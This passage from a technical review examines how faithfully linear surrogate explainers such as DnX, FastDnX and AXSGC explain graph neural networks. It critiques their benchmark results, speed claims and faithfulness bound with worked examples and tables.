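Here aᵤ is the propagation weight of node u for node v. Because δ depends on the difference between two columns of Θ, adding the same vector to every column doesn't change δ. Abductive explanations are therefore unaffected by this ambiguity in Θ, which can reverse a FastDnX ranking.

Now suppose that we fix the pairs in a set S and let someone erase any of the others. In the worst case, the pairs that support c disappear and those that support c′ stay. The lead that remains is the worst-case margin:

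margin(c′, S) = Σ δ over the pairs in S + Σ min(0, δ) over the other candidates

S fixes the prediction if this margin is at least zero for every rival. AXSGC starts with every candidate pair in S and tries deleting each one in turn. It keeps the deletion if all margins stay at or above zero, and otherwise restores the pair. One pass is enough because deletions never raise a margin, so a pair that fails the test once would fail it again later.

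The pass makes |C_v| tests, and each test adds up |C_v| terms for each of the C − 1 rivals, where C is the number of classes, so the pass takes O((C − 1)|C_v|²) operations. Keeping a running total for each rival would reduce this to O((C − 1)|C_v|), because deleting a pair reduces a margin by exactly max(0, δ), and each test would then need only one subtraction per rival. The largest explanation that Cavalcante and Rocha found on Pubmed has 45,288 pairs. With three classes, the published procedure needs at least 4 billion operations for that node, while running totals would need on the order of 100,000 if C_v is not much larger than the explanation.

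### Minimal explanations are not unique

In this example, a node has two possible classes and four candidate pairs, which contribute 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 to the margin. The table shows two passes that try the same deletions in different orders. Both start from a margin of 0.7.

| Step | Pass 1 deletes | Margin | Pass 2 deletes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1, so it goes back |
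| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.2, so it goes back | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explanation | 0.5 only | 0.3 | 0.3 only | 0.1 |

Deleting the −0.2 pair never changes the margin, because the worst case already includes that pair. Pass 1 ends with only the 0.5 pair, and pass 2 ends with only the 0.3 pair. Both results are correct, but they share no pairs. A reader who sees only the second explanation might conclude that the SGC does not use its strongest evidence.

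With two classes, deleting the smallest contributions first always leaves a smallest explanation, because it reverses the selection procedure of Marques-Silva and colleagues. AXSGC uses a fixed order that doesn't depend on the contributions, so some of its explanations may be longer than necessary.

The guarantee is also narrower than in the general definition. AXSGC's guarantee covers erasing words that are present, but not adding words that are absent. For example, if a neighbouring paper lacks a word that would contribute −0.4, adding it would lower the margin of the first explanation from 0.3 to −0.1 and could change the class. The guarantee also assumes a fixed graph, so it doesn't cover adding or removing a citation.

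### From single explanations to rules

An abductive explanation names particular neighbours, so it can't be applied directly to other nodes. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore replace each node-feature pair with a more general statement of the form "the explanation contains feature j at some node k hops away". They train a decision tree to predict the SGC's class from these statements, and each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule. They compare these rules with those of LogicXGNN, which describes nodes by their local graph structure and learned vectors. Both methods explain the same SGC with trees of depth at most 12.

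| Dataset | SGC accuracy | Median explanation size (pairs) | Largest explanation (pairs) | AXSGC agreement | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN agreement | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100.0% | 2 | 31 | 100.0% | 6 | 100.0% | 4 |
| Cora | 74.4% | 32 | 2,426 | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 61.7% | 35 | 1,238 | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| Pubmed | 99.9% | 292 | 45,288 | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

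In their conclusion, Cavalcante and Rocha report that their method improves agreement by "up to 30.2%" and reduces the number of rules by up to 83.8%. These best cases come from different datasets. The first is a difference of 30.2 percentage points on Pubmed, and the second is from Citeseer, where agreement rose by only 6.9 points. On BA-Shapes, both methods agree with the SGC on every test node, but AXSGC needs more rules.

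The Pubmed result is hard to trust. Wu and colleagues got 78.9 percent accuracy with the same kind of model, and turning the features into zeros and ones is unlikely to raise this to 99.9 percent. The table may contain an error, or the test may have included training nodes. Without Pubmed, the largest gain is 12.1 points, on Cora.

The individual explanations on the citation networks are also long. A typical node needs 32 pairs on Cora and 292 on Pubmed. The rules are shorter, averaging about eight conditions on Cora and four on Pubmed. They are also fairly general. The ten broadest AXSGC rules cover 79.8 percent of the nodes on Cora, compared with 34.6 percent for LogicXGNN's ten broadest.

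However, the rules have no guarantee, and applying one to a new node requires the SGC's prediction. The conditions refer to the node's abductive explanation, which AXSGC can compute only after the SGC has predicted a class. The explanation tends to contain words that favour this class, so the tree's input includes strong hints about the answer it is supposed to predict. This probably accounts for some of AXSGC's advantage over LogicXGNN.

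The broadest rule on BA-Shapes places a node outside the houses if the node's explanation includes its own high degree and doesn't include a direct neighbour with degree two. Cavalcante and Rocha interpret the second condition as meaning that no such neighbour exists, but it also holds if AXSGC deleted an existing one from the explanation. Since the order of deletion can determine which pairs remain, a different order could produce different rules for the same SGC.

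### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, give every input a score instead of selecting a sufficient set. Every input starts at a baseline value, such as its average, and the inputs switch to their actual values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, and an input that never affects the output scores zero.

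In a linear model, switching an input has the same effect in every order, so there is nothing to average. If input j has weight wⱼ and value xⱼ, its Shapley value is

φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

where E[xⱼ] is the input's average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) states this formula for independent inputs, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a proof. For an SGC logit, the weight of feature j at node u is its propagation weight times the entry of Θ for that feature and class. Adding up the features of a node gives the node's own Shapley value.

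With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values equal the contributions from the previous section, which were 0.417, −0.340 and 0.500 on the three-node path. A different baseline can change them. The nodes had values XⱼΘ of 1, −1 and 3, which average 1. With this average as the baseline, the Shapley values become 0, −0.680 and 0.333. Node 1 had the second-largest influence and now has none, because its value equals the average.

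Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, identified two limits on this shortcut. Even with independent inputs, exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, so the formula applies to the SGC's logits but not to its probabilities. Computing them is also intractable for linear models when the method has to account for dependence between inputs. Papers that cite each other often share words, so independence is a poor assumption on Cora. A fixed baseline avoids this problem because the formula then holds exactly, but it may produce combinations of words that no real paper contains.

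### Exact Shapley values without a linear surrogate

Computing exact Shapley values for a graph with n nodes generally means running the model on all 2ⁿ combinations of actual and baseline nodes. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) reduced this number for predictions about whole graphs in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, uses the fact that nodes can interact only if they lie in the same receptive field. It needs at most n · 2ᵐ model calls, where m is the size of the largest receptive field. For one 30-atom molecule, it needed 7,693 calls instead of about a billion.

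GraphSHAP-IQ requires the network to combine its final node vectors linearly, and the number of network calls still grows exponentially with the size of the receptive field. Explaining one node's prediction with 50 nodes in the receptive field would take 2⁵⁰ calls, or about a quadrillion, while explaining an SGC's prediction takes 50 short multiplications.

More flexible surrogates can also reduce computation. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) train a tensor network, a set of small linked tables arranged like the graph, to imitate the original network on masked copies of one graph. They compute exact Shapley values on this surrogate. On small molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the true values. But in a timing test on 20 such molecules, a single explanation took TN-SHAP-G 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 for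 GraphSHAP-IQ. TN-SHAP-G's total time matched GraphSHAP-IQ's only after about 20 requests for the same molecule, and a GraphSHAP-IQ user could store the first answer instead of recomputing it. A faster training setup took about four seconds per molecule.

Another option is to design the original network so that exact attributions take little computation. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, replace ReLU with a function that adds to each number a multiple of its square. The network's logits are then polynomials in the node features, so Aumann-Shapley values, a continuous version of Shapley values, can be computed exactly from 2^(L−1) gradient evaluations for a network with L layers, or four for a three-layer network. As with B-cos networks, this doesn't help to explain a conventional network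 that is already trained.

### Guarantees for the SGC and for the original network

Cavalcante and Rocha explain SGCs directly, so their guarantee applies to the model that made the prediction. If the SGC is a surrogate, the guarantee still applies only to the SGC. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls it a conjecture that a surrogate's formal explanations are accurate enough for the original model, and says earlier work had not confirmed this in practice. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) still listed the question as open.

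For TN-SHAP-G, Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if the surrogate's output is within ε of the original network's on every masked input, their Shapley values differ by at most 2ε. DnX doesn't establish such an ε, because it fits the SGC only to the network's outputs on the unmasked graph.

Even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with the network on that graph can give abductive explanations that fail for the network. Suppose a network assigns papers to a class only if they contain both of two words, and every paper in the graph contains either both words or neither. A linear surrogate could give each word a weight of 0.5, assign the class whenever the total exceeds 0.4, and agree with the network on every paper. Either word alone would be an abductive explanation for the surrogate, since 0.5 is above 0.4, but erasing the other word would change the network's prediction.

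Distillation on Cora compares the two models at 2,708 nodes. If an abductive explanation for one node leaves 60 pairs free, its guarantee covers 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) versions of the input, and distillation has compared the models on only one of them.

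## How accurate and how fast are explanations from linear surrogates?

Most of the evidence on DnX and FastDnX comes from one set of experiments, in which Pereira and colleagues tested both methods on eleven graphs. Six are synthetic and follow the pattern of BA-Shapes, which is one of the six and is called BA-House here. Each has between 700 and 1,400 nodes and consists of a base graph with many copies of a motif attached. The base is a binary tree in Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grids. In the other four, it is a Barabási-Albert (BA) graph, a random graph with some highly connected nodes.

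Bitcoin-Alpha and Bitcoin-OTC are real networks of 3,783 and 5,881 Bitcoin traders, who rate their trust in each other from −10 to 10. The task is to predict whether an account is trustworthy, and experts supplied the correct explanations. The other three graphs are the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Their correct explanations are unknown, so they appear only in the fidelity-minus tests.

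Pereira and colleagues mainly explained a three-layer GCN, but they also used GIN, ARMA (which replaces the GCN's averaging with a more flexible filter) and a gated graph network. The baselines were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGMExplainer, although only PGMExplainer could run on GIN, because the software library didn't support edge masks for that architecture. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges, so they gave each node the average score of its edges.

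### Explanation accuracy on the synthetic graphs

The table gives the percentage of motif nodes that each method recovered when explaining the GCN.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PGMExplainer | DnX | FastDnX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 77.5 | 95.0 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| BA-Community | 64.7 | 70.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| BA-Grids | 89.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| BA-Bottle | 73.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
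| Tree-Cycles | 77.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Tree-Grids | 71.1 | 76.7 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 85.0 |

FastDnX came first on all four BA graphs and PGMExplainer on both tree graphs. The other architectures gave similar results, and across all four architectures FastDnX came first in 15 of the 16 comparisons on BA graphs and none of the eight on tree graphs. It trailed by the most on Tree-Cycles with the gated network, where it recovered 76.8 percent of the motif nodes and PGMExplainer recovered 94.1 percent. DnX, which solves an optimisation problem for each prediction, was more accurate than the simple FastDnX formula in only three of the 24 cases.

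FastDnX's accuracy also varied less across architectures than PGMExplainer's on some graphs. On BA-Community, PGMExplainer's accuracy fell from 92.2 percent for the GCN to 67.5 percent for ARMA, while FastDnX stayed between 93.5 and 95.4 percent for all four architectures. This may be a sign of robustness, or it may mean that FastDnX's scores depend mostly on the graph and hardly at all on the network being explained.

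### The Bitcoin networks

On the Bitcoin networks, Pereira and colleagues measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked nodes that belong to the experts' explanation. For the GCN on Bitcoin-Alpha, 95.8 percent of DnX's top three nodes were correct, compared with 81.5 percent for PGExplainer, the best baseline. On Bitcoin-OTC, the figures were 94.8 percent for DnX and 82.4 percent for GNNExplainer.

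The size of this lead depends on which nodes the methods can choose from. Vu and Thai, who developed PGMExplainer, considered only direct neighbours, even though a three-layer GCN can use nodes up to three hops away. With direct neighbours only, DnX scored 92.2 percent on Bitcoin-Alpha and PGMExplainer 87.3 percent. With all nodes within three hops, PGMExplainer dropped to 67.0 percent. The wider setting is fairer because it doesn't exclude nodes the GCN may have used. But Pereira and colleagues ran it on only 500 test nodes, compared with 2,000 for the narrower setting, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

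DnX also beat FastDnX here, by six points on Bitcoin-Alpha, although FastDnX had nearly always done better on the synthetic graphs. The paper does not explain the reversal.

### Edge scores

PGExplainer did much better at ranking edges than at ranking nodes. Pereira and colleagues measured edge ranking by AUC, where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is a perfect ranking. PGExplainer won 12 of the 18 comparisons it took part in on synthetic graphs. For the GCN on BA-Community, it scored 99.9 percent and FastDnX scored 93.0 percent.

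On the same graph, PGExplainer recovered only 70.6 percent of the motif nodes. Its ranking of the edges was almost perfect, so the conversion to node scores probably caused many of the misses. A motif node can have edges that lead out of the motif, and the low scores of those edges pull down the node's average. The edge tests use the opposite conversion, giving each edge the sum of its endpoints' scores, which puts DnX and FastDnX at a disadvantage. Each kind of method therefore has an advantage when tested in its own format, and the node results alone make the surrogates look better than they are.

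On Bitcoin-OTC, DnX led GNNExplainer by 12.4 points in top-three precision but by only 0.8 points on edges, where it scored 98.1 percent and GNNExplainer 97.3 percent. FastDnX scored 99.1 percent on edges, and PGExplainer scored 54.2 percent, barely better than chance.

### Fidelity-minus

Fidelity-minus doesn't require a known explanation, so it can be compared across all the graphs. On BA-House, all five methods scored exactly 0.035, even though GNNExplainer had found 77.5 percent of the motif nodes and FastDnX 99.6 percent. The metric therefore didn't reflect the difference between a mediocre selection and a nearly complete one. On Tree-Grids and BA-Bottle, DnX scored within 0.002 of zero. On BA-Community, however, every method scored between −0.232 and −0.290, and PGExplainer was closest to zero.

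Fidelity-minus scores differed very little on the citation networks. When explanations kept half of the graph, DnX and FastDnX both scored 0.000 on Cora, PGMExplainer scored 0.011, and GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored 0.014. Pereira and colleagues held out a tenth of the nodes for testing, which is about 271 papers on Cora. If they computed fidelity-minus on these papers, the difference between 0.000 and 0.014 is about four papers.

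The methods differed more clearly on the Bitcoin networks. At the same level on Bitcoin-Alpha, FastDnX scored 0.004 and DnX 0.012, while the three other methods scored between 0.102 and 0.148. But GNNExplainer did slightly better than both surrogate methods there at another level, so even this lead depends on how much of the graph the explanation keeps.

### Speed

The paper's introduction reports that FastDnX is up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer. The results section reports that it is more than 40,000 times faster than PGMExplainer on the two Bitcoin networks, and the conclusion reports that it is at least 200 times faster than "relevant baselines" on real-world tasks.

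These timings are supposed to include distillation. Pereira and colleagues divided the distillation time by the number of nodes to be explained and added the result to the time for each explanation. On Bitcoin-Alpha, distilling the GCN took 28.3 seconds, or 0.057 seconds for each of 500 nodes. A PGMExplainer explanation that took 40,000 times as long would take about 38 minutes, which is plausible because PGMExplainer could take up to an hour on Pubmed.

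The figure of 65,000 is harder to believe. Of the eight graphs with published distillation times, BA-Grids is the one where distillation could add the least time per explanation. It took 2.7 seconds for 1,020 nodes, or 0.0027 seconds per explanation if FastDnX explained every node. GNNExplainer would have to take almost three minutes per explanation to be 65,000 times slower. Yet in the experiments of *GNNShap* (2024), which introduces a faster way to estimate Shapley values for edges, GNNExplainer needed only 96 seconds for 100 nodes of Cora. The differences in hardware and networks are probably too small to explain the gap. The 65,000 may leave out distillation, or it may refer to PGMExplainer instead.

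Averaging the distillation time over many nodes also hides the wait before the first explanation. Explaining a single prediction on Bitcoin-Alpha would first require 28 seconds to distill the surrogate. If GNNExplainer takes about one second per prediction there, as it did on Cora, FastDnX is faster only after about 28 predictions.

Pereira and colleagues didn't compare their methods with plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Computing gradients takes one backward pass through the network. In *GNNShap*, this took 0.35 seconds for 100 nodes of Cora, or 0.0035 seconds per node, which is close to the lowest possible distillation time per node on BA-Grids. Removing the 30 percent of edges that gradients ranked lowest changed the predicted probability by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.030 for GNNExplainer (a smaller change is better).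 So FastDnX, though much faster than GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, may be no faster than gradients. Its main advantage over them is that it needs only the network's outputs.

### Agreement with the original network

The surrogate's agreement with the GCN ranged from 86.6 percent on BA-Community to 99.9 percent on BA-Grids, and was 90.4 percent on Bitcoin-Alpha and 89.1 percent on Bitcoin-OTC. For the other three architectures, agreement ranged from 88.1 to 100 percent. The paper gives no agreement figures for the citation networks.

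Pereira and colleagues trained the surrogate on the network's predictions for all nodes, leaving none to test it on. The figures therefore measure how well the SGC fit the predictions it was trained on, and agreement on new nodes could be lower. The fit is still informative for someone who only wants to explain predictions on the same graph. On Bitcoin-OTC, about one in nine of the network's predictions is explained by a surrogate that predicts a different class.

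The surrogate agreed with the GCN least on BA-Community, but its explanations there were still good. The GCN was also least accurate on this graph, at 85.6 percent, so the surrogate had many mistakes to imitate. Pereira and colleagues argue that the surrogate only had to tell houses from the rest of the graph, because they tested explanations only for motif nodes. However, another of their experiments suggests that a good score on this graph doesn't require a surrogate.

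### Ranking nodes without the network

In that experiment, Pereira and colleagues ranked the nodes for each prediction using only the propagation weights, the entries of Ã^L with L = 3. These weights depend only on the links in the graph, so the ranking is the same for every neural network, even an untrained one.

| Dataset | Best of the five explainers for the GCN | FastDnX | Propagation weights alone |
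|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| BA-Community | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.1 |
| BA-Grids | 93.9 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| BA-Bottle | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 94.1 | 87.3 | 95.9 |
| Tree-Grids | 86.8 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

The propagation weights would have ranked first on every graph. They don't change with the architecture, so one can also compare them with the results for ARMA, GIN and the gated network, assuming the test nodes were the same. An explainer scored higher than the weights in only two of the 24 combinations of graph and architecture, by 0.1 and 0.2 points.

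The weights work so well because motif nodes have few neighbours and the base nodes of a BA graph have many. If two connected house nodes have three neighbours each, the one-step weight between them is 1/√(4 × 4), or 0.25. The weight between one of them and a neighbouring base node with 15 neighbours is 1/√(4 × 16), or 0.125. With more steps, the weight that enters the base graph also spreads over many nodes, while much of the rest stays in the house. Pereira and colleagues' degree plots show almost no overlap between motif and base nodes on the BA graphs. On the tree graphs the degrees overlap considerably, and the weights did less well.

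FastDnX multiplies the same propagation weight by a factor that depends on the learned matrix Θ. Ranking by propagation weights alone therefore omits everything FastDnX learned from the network, yet it was more accurate on all six graphs, by as much as 8.6 points on Tree-Cycles. So when FastDnX beats PGMExplainer on a BA graph, it may do so because its formula contains the propagation weights, rather than because distillation captured how the GCN works.

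This doesn't show that the explanations are wrong. The learned factor may lower the score because the GCN uses nodes outside the motif, in which case FastDnX describes the GCN better than the planted motif does. Explanation accuracy can't determine whether this is so, and for the same reason, the higher scores of other methods on the tree graphs are only weak evidence against FastDnX. The Bitcoin results might be better evidence, since experts chose those explanations. But Pereira and colleagues don't report how the propagation weights perform on the Bitcoin networks, so the 95.8 percent could have a similar cause.

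### Why planted motifs are a poor answer key

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer had already criticised such benchmarks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). One problem they identified, as summarised in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), is that a trivial explanation, such as the nearest neighbours, may match the planted motif. The propagation weights are a clear example of such an explanation.

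Another problem is that the network may not use the motif. Suppose one motif marks class A and a second marks class B. A network can learn to detect only the second motif and use its bias terms to predict A whenever that motif is missing. A faithful explainer would then not report the first motif, and a method that did report it would be scored as fully correct even though its explanation was false. A network may also be poorly trained, so that a faithful explanation of it looks like a failure of the explainer.

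Even a network that uses the motif may need only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside a house led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. If a GCN recognised houses by the triangle, a method that returned exactly those three of the house's five nodes would have an explanation accuracy of 60 percent.

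Faber and colleagues proposed new datasets to avoid these problems, and Pereira and colleagues tried two of them with a two-layer GCN. FastDnX scored 94.0 percent on Community and 99.5 percent on Negative evidence. The propagation weights scored 93.0 and 99.6 percent, so these datasets can't separate the two rankings either. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the criticism of the older benchmarks and introduces a generator of synthetic graphs meant to avoid the same problems. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, drop planted motifs altogether, arguing that an explanation should reflect what the model does.

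### Tests by other researchers

Two later studies by other groups included DnX or FastDnX, and neither found the lead that Pereira and colleagues had reported. The more detailed one, *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025), introduced a benchmark of 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with explicit rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. The networks classify whole molecules, a task that Pereira and colleagues didn't expect their methods to handle without changes.

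Proszewska and colleagues also checked whether the networks followed the rules. When they replaced the relevant atoms with carbon, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of a network trained to detect boron fell from 99.8 percent to zero. For tasks like this one, the rule is a much safer standard for judging explanations than a planted motif.

Their benchmark has two scores. When the pattern is present, an AUC measures whether its atoms rank above the others. When it is absent, no atom should stand out, and the score is the share of molecules in which none does. For GIN, their most accurate network, the results were:

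| Method | Pattern present (AUC) | Pattern absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Plain gradients | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| FastDnX | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| DnX | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The two surrogate methods had the lowest averages of all 14 methods that scored nodes. When the pattern was present, FastDnX did slightly better than GNNExplainer, but its results varied greatly between tasks. Its AUC was 0.44 for a set of complex substructures that interfere with drug screening and 0.40 for large rings, both worse than chance. Its overall average was 0.69, so it must have averaged about 0.80 on the other five tasks.

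Proszewska and colleagues had expected surrogates to do poorly where a simple model can't imitate the network, as with rings. They also point out that a linear decomposition can't express the absence of a pattern. FastDnX divides the score among the atoms whether or not the pattern is present, and an unusual atom can easily get an unusual share. Both reasons are plausible, but the study doesn't report how closely its surrogates agree with the network, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from poor imitation and how much from the way FastDnX extracts explanations.

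Akkas and Azad (2025), in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, tested FastDnX on node classification, the task it was designed for. They computed an explanation for every node, averaged each edge's scores, and deleted the lowest-scoring edges. They then ran the trained network on the smaller graph, without retraining it, to see how much accuracy it lost. They tested a two-layer GCN and a graph attention network on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and a computer science co-authorship graph.

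The best method was GNNShap, which Akkas and Azad had developed themselves. On Cora, it could remove 80 percent of the edges while reducing accuracy by less than two percent. Akkas and Azad found no significant differences among the other explainers, so FastDnX did about as well as plain gradients. FastDnX may have been at a disadvantage because it scores nodes, and those scores had to be converted into edge scores by averaging each edge's two endpoints. PGExplainer tended to do worst, although it had done best in most of the edge comparisons on planted motifs.

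## When does an explanation of the surrogate hold for the original network?

Pereira and colleagues support explaining a surrogate with theory as well as experiments. They prove an upper bound on how unfaithful a DnX explanation can be to the original network, and the bound falls as the distillation error falls. The proof is valid, but it requires the surrogate to imitate the network on masked graphs, whereas distillation uses only the unmasked graph.

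### The bound and its proof

To test an explanation, Pereira and colleagues multiply each node's features by its weight in the mask and run the model again. The unfaithfulness is the Euclidean distance between the class probabilities with and without the mask. They average this distance over the graph and a set of copies with small random numbers added to the features, so a faithful explanation also has to hold for slightly different inputs.

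Let Φ(G) be the original network's class probabilities for the explained node, Ψ(G) the surrogate's, and M(G) the masked graph. For a single graph, the bound is

‖Φ(G) − Φ(M(G))‖ ≤ γ‖ΔÃ^L‖ + 2α

Here α is the distillation error, the largest distance between the two models' probabilities. ΔÃ^L is the change that the mask makes to the propagation weights, which is aⱼ(1 − eⱼ) for a node with propagation weight aⱼ and mask weight eⱼ. The constant γ depends on the size of the features and of the surrogate's weights Θ.

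The proof adds and subtracts the surrogate's outputs:

Φ(G) − Φ(M(G)) = [Φ(G) − Ψ(G)] + [Ψ(G) − Ψ(M(G))] + [Ψ(M(G)) − Φ(M(G))]

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The unfaithfulness is therefore at most the sum of three terms:

- the full-graph gap, ‖Φ(G) − Ψ(G)‖, which is the distance between the two models on the unmasked graph
- the surrogate change, ‖Ψ(G) − Ψ(M(G))‖, which is the effect of the mask on the surrogate
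- the masked-graph gap, ‖Ψ(M(G)) − Φ(M(G))‖, which is the distance between the two models on the masked graph

The surrogate's output changes by at most γ‖ΔÃ^L‖, because its logits are linear in the propagation weights, so the mask can change them by at most ‖XΘ‖ times ‖ΔÃ^L‖, and the softmax never increases a distance. If each of the two gaps is at most α, they add at most 2α in total, which completes the proof. With noisy copies, the same argument applies to each copy and then to the average.

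The masked-graph gap is the weak point, because distillation trains the surrogate to match the original network only on full graphs. A small training error therefore doesn't show that the two models are also close on masked graphs. The same problem applies to the noisy copies, which distillation doesn't use either.

Suppose the surrogate change is 0.05 and the models differ by 0.03 on the full graph. If they also differ by at most 0.03 on the masked graph, the unfaithfulness is at most 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.11. If they differ by 0.4 on the masked graph, the limit rises to 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.48. With two classes, a distance of 0.11 means the predicted class loses at most 0.08 in probability, while a distance of 0.48 allows a loss of 0.34, which could reverse many predictions.

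A large masked-graph gap is plausible because DnX masks scale node features down sharply. The mask weights add up to one, so with 50 nodes in the receptive field the average weight is 0.02. Features that were 0 or 1 in the data become 0 or about 0.02, and neither model was trained on such inputs.

The published agreement figures can't be used as values of α, even on the full graph. They measure how often the top classes match, while α is a distance between probabilities. With two classes, if the network gives one a probability of 0.95 and the surrogate gives it 0.55, the top classes match but the distance is 0.57. Pereira and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for Gaussian noise, which gives the probability that the unfaithfulness stays below a chosen level. It contains the same 2α term, so it has the same problem.

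### A loose bound

Even with a perfect surrogate, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the three-node path from the section on linear surrogates, the best DnX mask put all its weight on node 3. If we add a second class whose logit is always zero, masking lowers the predicted probability from 0.640 to 0.622, so the class probabilities before and after masking are only 0.025 apart. The bound depends on the lengths of two vectors. The first, ΔÃ^L, is (0.417, 0.340, 0), with length 0.538, and the second contains the values of XΘ, which are 1, −1 and 3, with length 3.32. The bound is therefore at least 1.78, but two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart.

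The bound can also be lower for a worse mask. Among all masks that add up to one, the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0 make ‖ΔÃ^L‖ smallest and lower the bound to 1.03. But this mask drops node 3, which contributes most to the prediction, and the actual distance rises to 0.158, more than six times its previous value. The bound misses this because ‖ΔÃ^L‖ depends only on the mask and the propagation weights, not on what each node's features contribute. Minimising it would rank nodes by propagation weight, the same ranking that did so well on the planted motifs without using the network.

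A simpler way to check a single explanation is to run the original network once on the masked graph, which gives the unfaithfulness directly, without any bound.

### The same predictions for different reasons

The masked-graph gap can be almost as large as possible even when the two models agree perfectly on the data. Consider a graph of separate pairs, each a paper linked to a dataset it uses. Papers can have a feature p, datasets can have a feature q, and in every pair p and q are either both 1 or both 0. Each node has one neighbour, so Ã and every power of it give a weight of 1/2 to the node itself and 1/2 to its partner.

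Suppose the original network gives q a weight of 20 and p a weight of 0, while the surrogate does the reverse. Both models add a bias of −5. In a pair where both features are 1, each model computes a logit of 20/2 − 5 = 5, or a probability of 0.993. In the other pairs, each computes a logit of −5, or a probability of 0.007. The outputs are identical at every node, so the distillation error on this graph is zero.

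For a paper with p = 1, the paper contributes 10 to the surrogate's logit and the dataset contributes 0, so the explanation is the paper. In the original network, the dataset contributes 10 and the paper 0, so the two correct explanations have no node in common. If we keep the paper's features and erase the dataset's, the surrogate's output doesn't change, but the original network's probability drops from 0.993 to 0.007. The full-graph gap and the surrogate change are both zero, and the masked-graph gap is 1.40.

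More training on the same kind of data wouldn't help. After averaging over neighbours, p and q have the same value at every node, so the distillation loss depends only on the sum of their weights. Gradient descent from zero would give each a weight of 10, and the surrogate would then attribute the prediction equally to the paper and the dataset, whichever of them the original network uses. Running the original network once with q erased would show which one it uses.

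*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves a general version of this result. An interpretable model can match a black box on every input and still use entirely different features, if the features it leaves out can be reconstructed from the ones it uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations mislead people. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation that left both out and mentioned prior jail terms and missed court dates instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's actual rules. Because the explanation was designed to mislead, the study shows how much harm a well-matched surrogate can do, but not how often such harm happens by accident.

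A surrogate can unintentionally misrepresent the original model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model in which race was important. But race correlates with other variables, so its importance in the linear model doesn't show that COMPAS uses it.

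### Students that never see the neighbours

Graph data often contain this kind of redundancy, because linked nodes tend to be similar. The clearest evidence comes from *Graph-less Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which distilled GraphSAGE, a message-passing network, for speed into a feed-forward network that reads only a node's own features. On Cora, GraphSAGE and the distilled network each classified 80.5 percent of test nodes correctly, while a feed-forward network trained on the labels reached 59.2 percent.

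An explanation of the distilled network can involve only the node itself, while GraphSAGE also uses the node's neighbours. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two networks agree on each node. Still, the distilled network clearly learned to give correct answers without access to the links that GraphSAGE had used to reach them.

However, the student had the advantage of training on the teacher's predictions for all nodes, including the test nodes, as the surrogate in DnX does. When Zhang and colleagues removed some nodes from the graph before training and tested on them, GraphSAGE got 81.3 percent and the student 73.8 percent. A student can therefore match its teacher much better on the nodes used for distillation than on new ones.

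More recent students do better. In *Distilling Graph Geometry*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a student that beats its GraphSAGE teacher on five of six datasets, though it still uses only a node's own features. The exception is Arxiv, a large citation network, where the student reached 64.6 percent and the teacher 70.7 percent. In such a graph, a node's neighbours seem to carry information that its own features lack.

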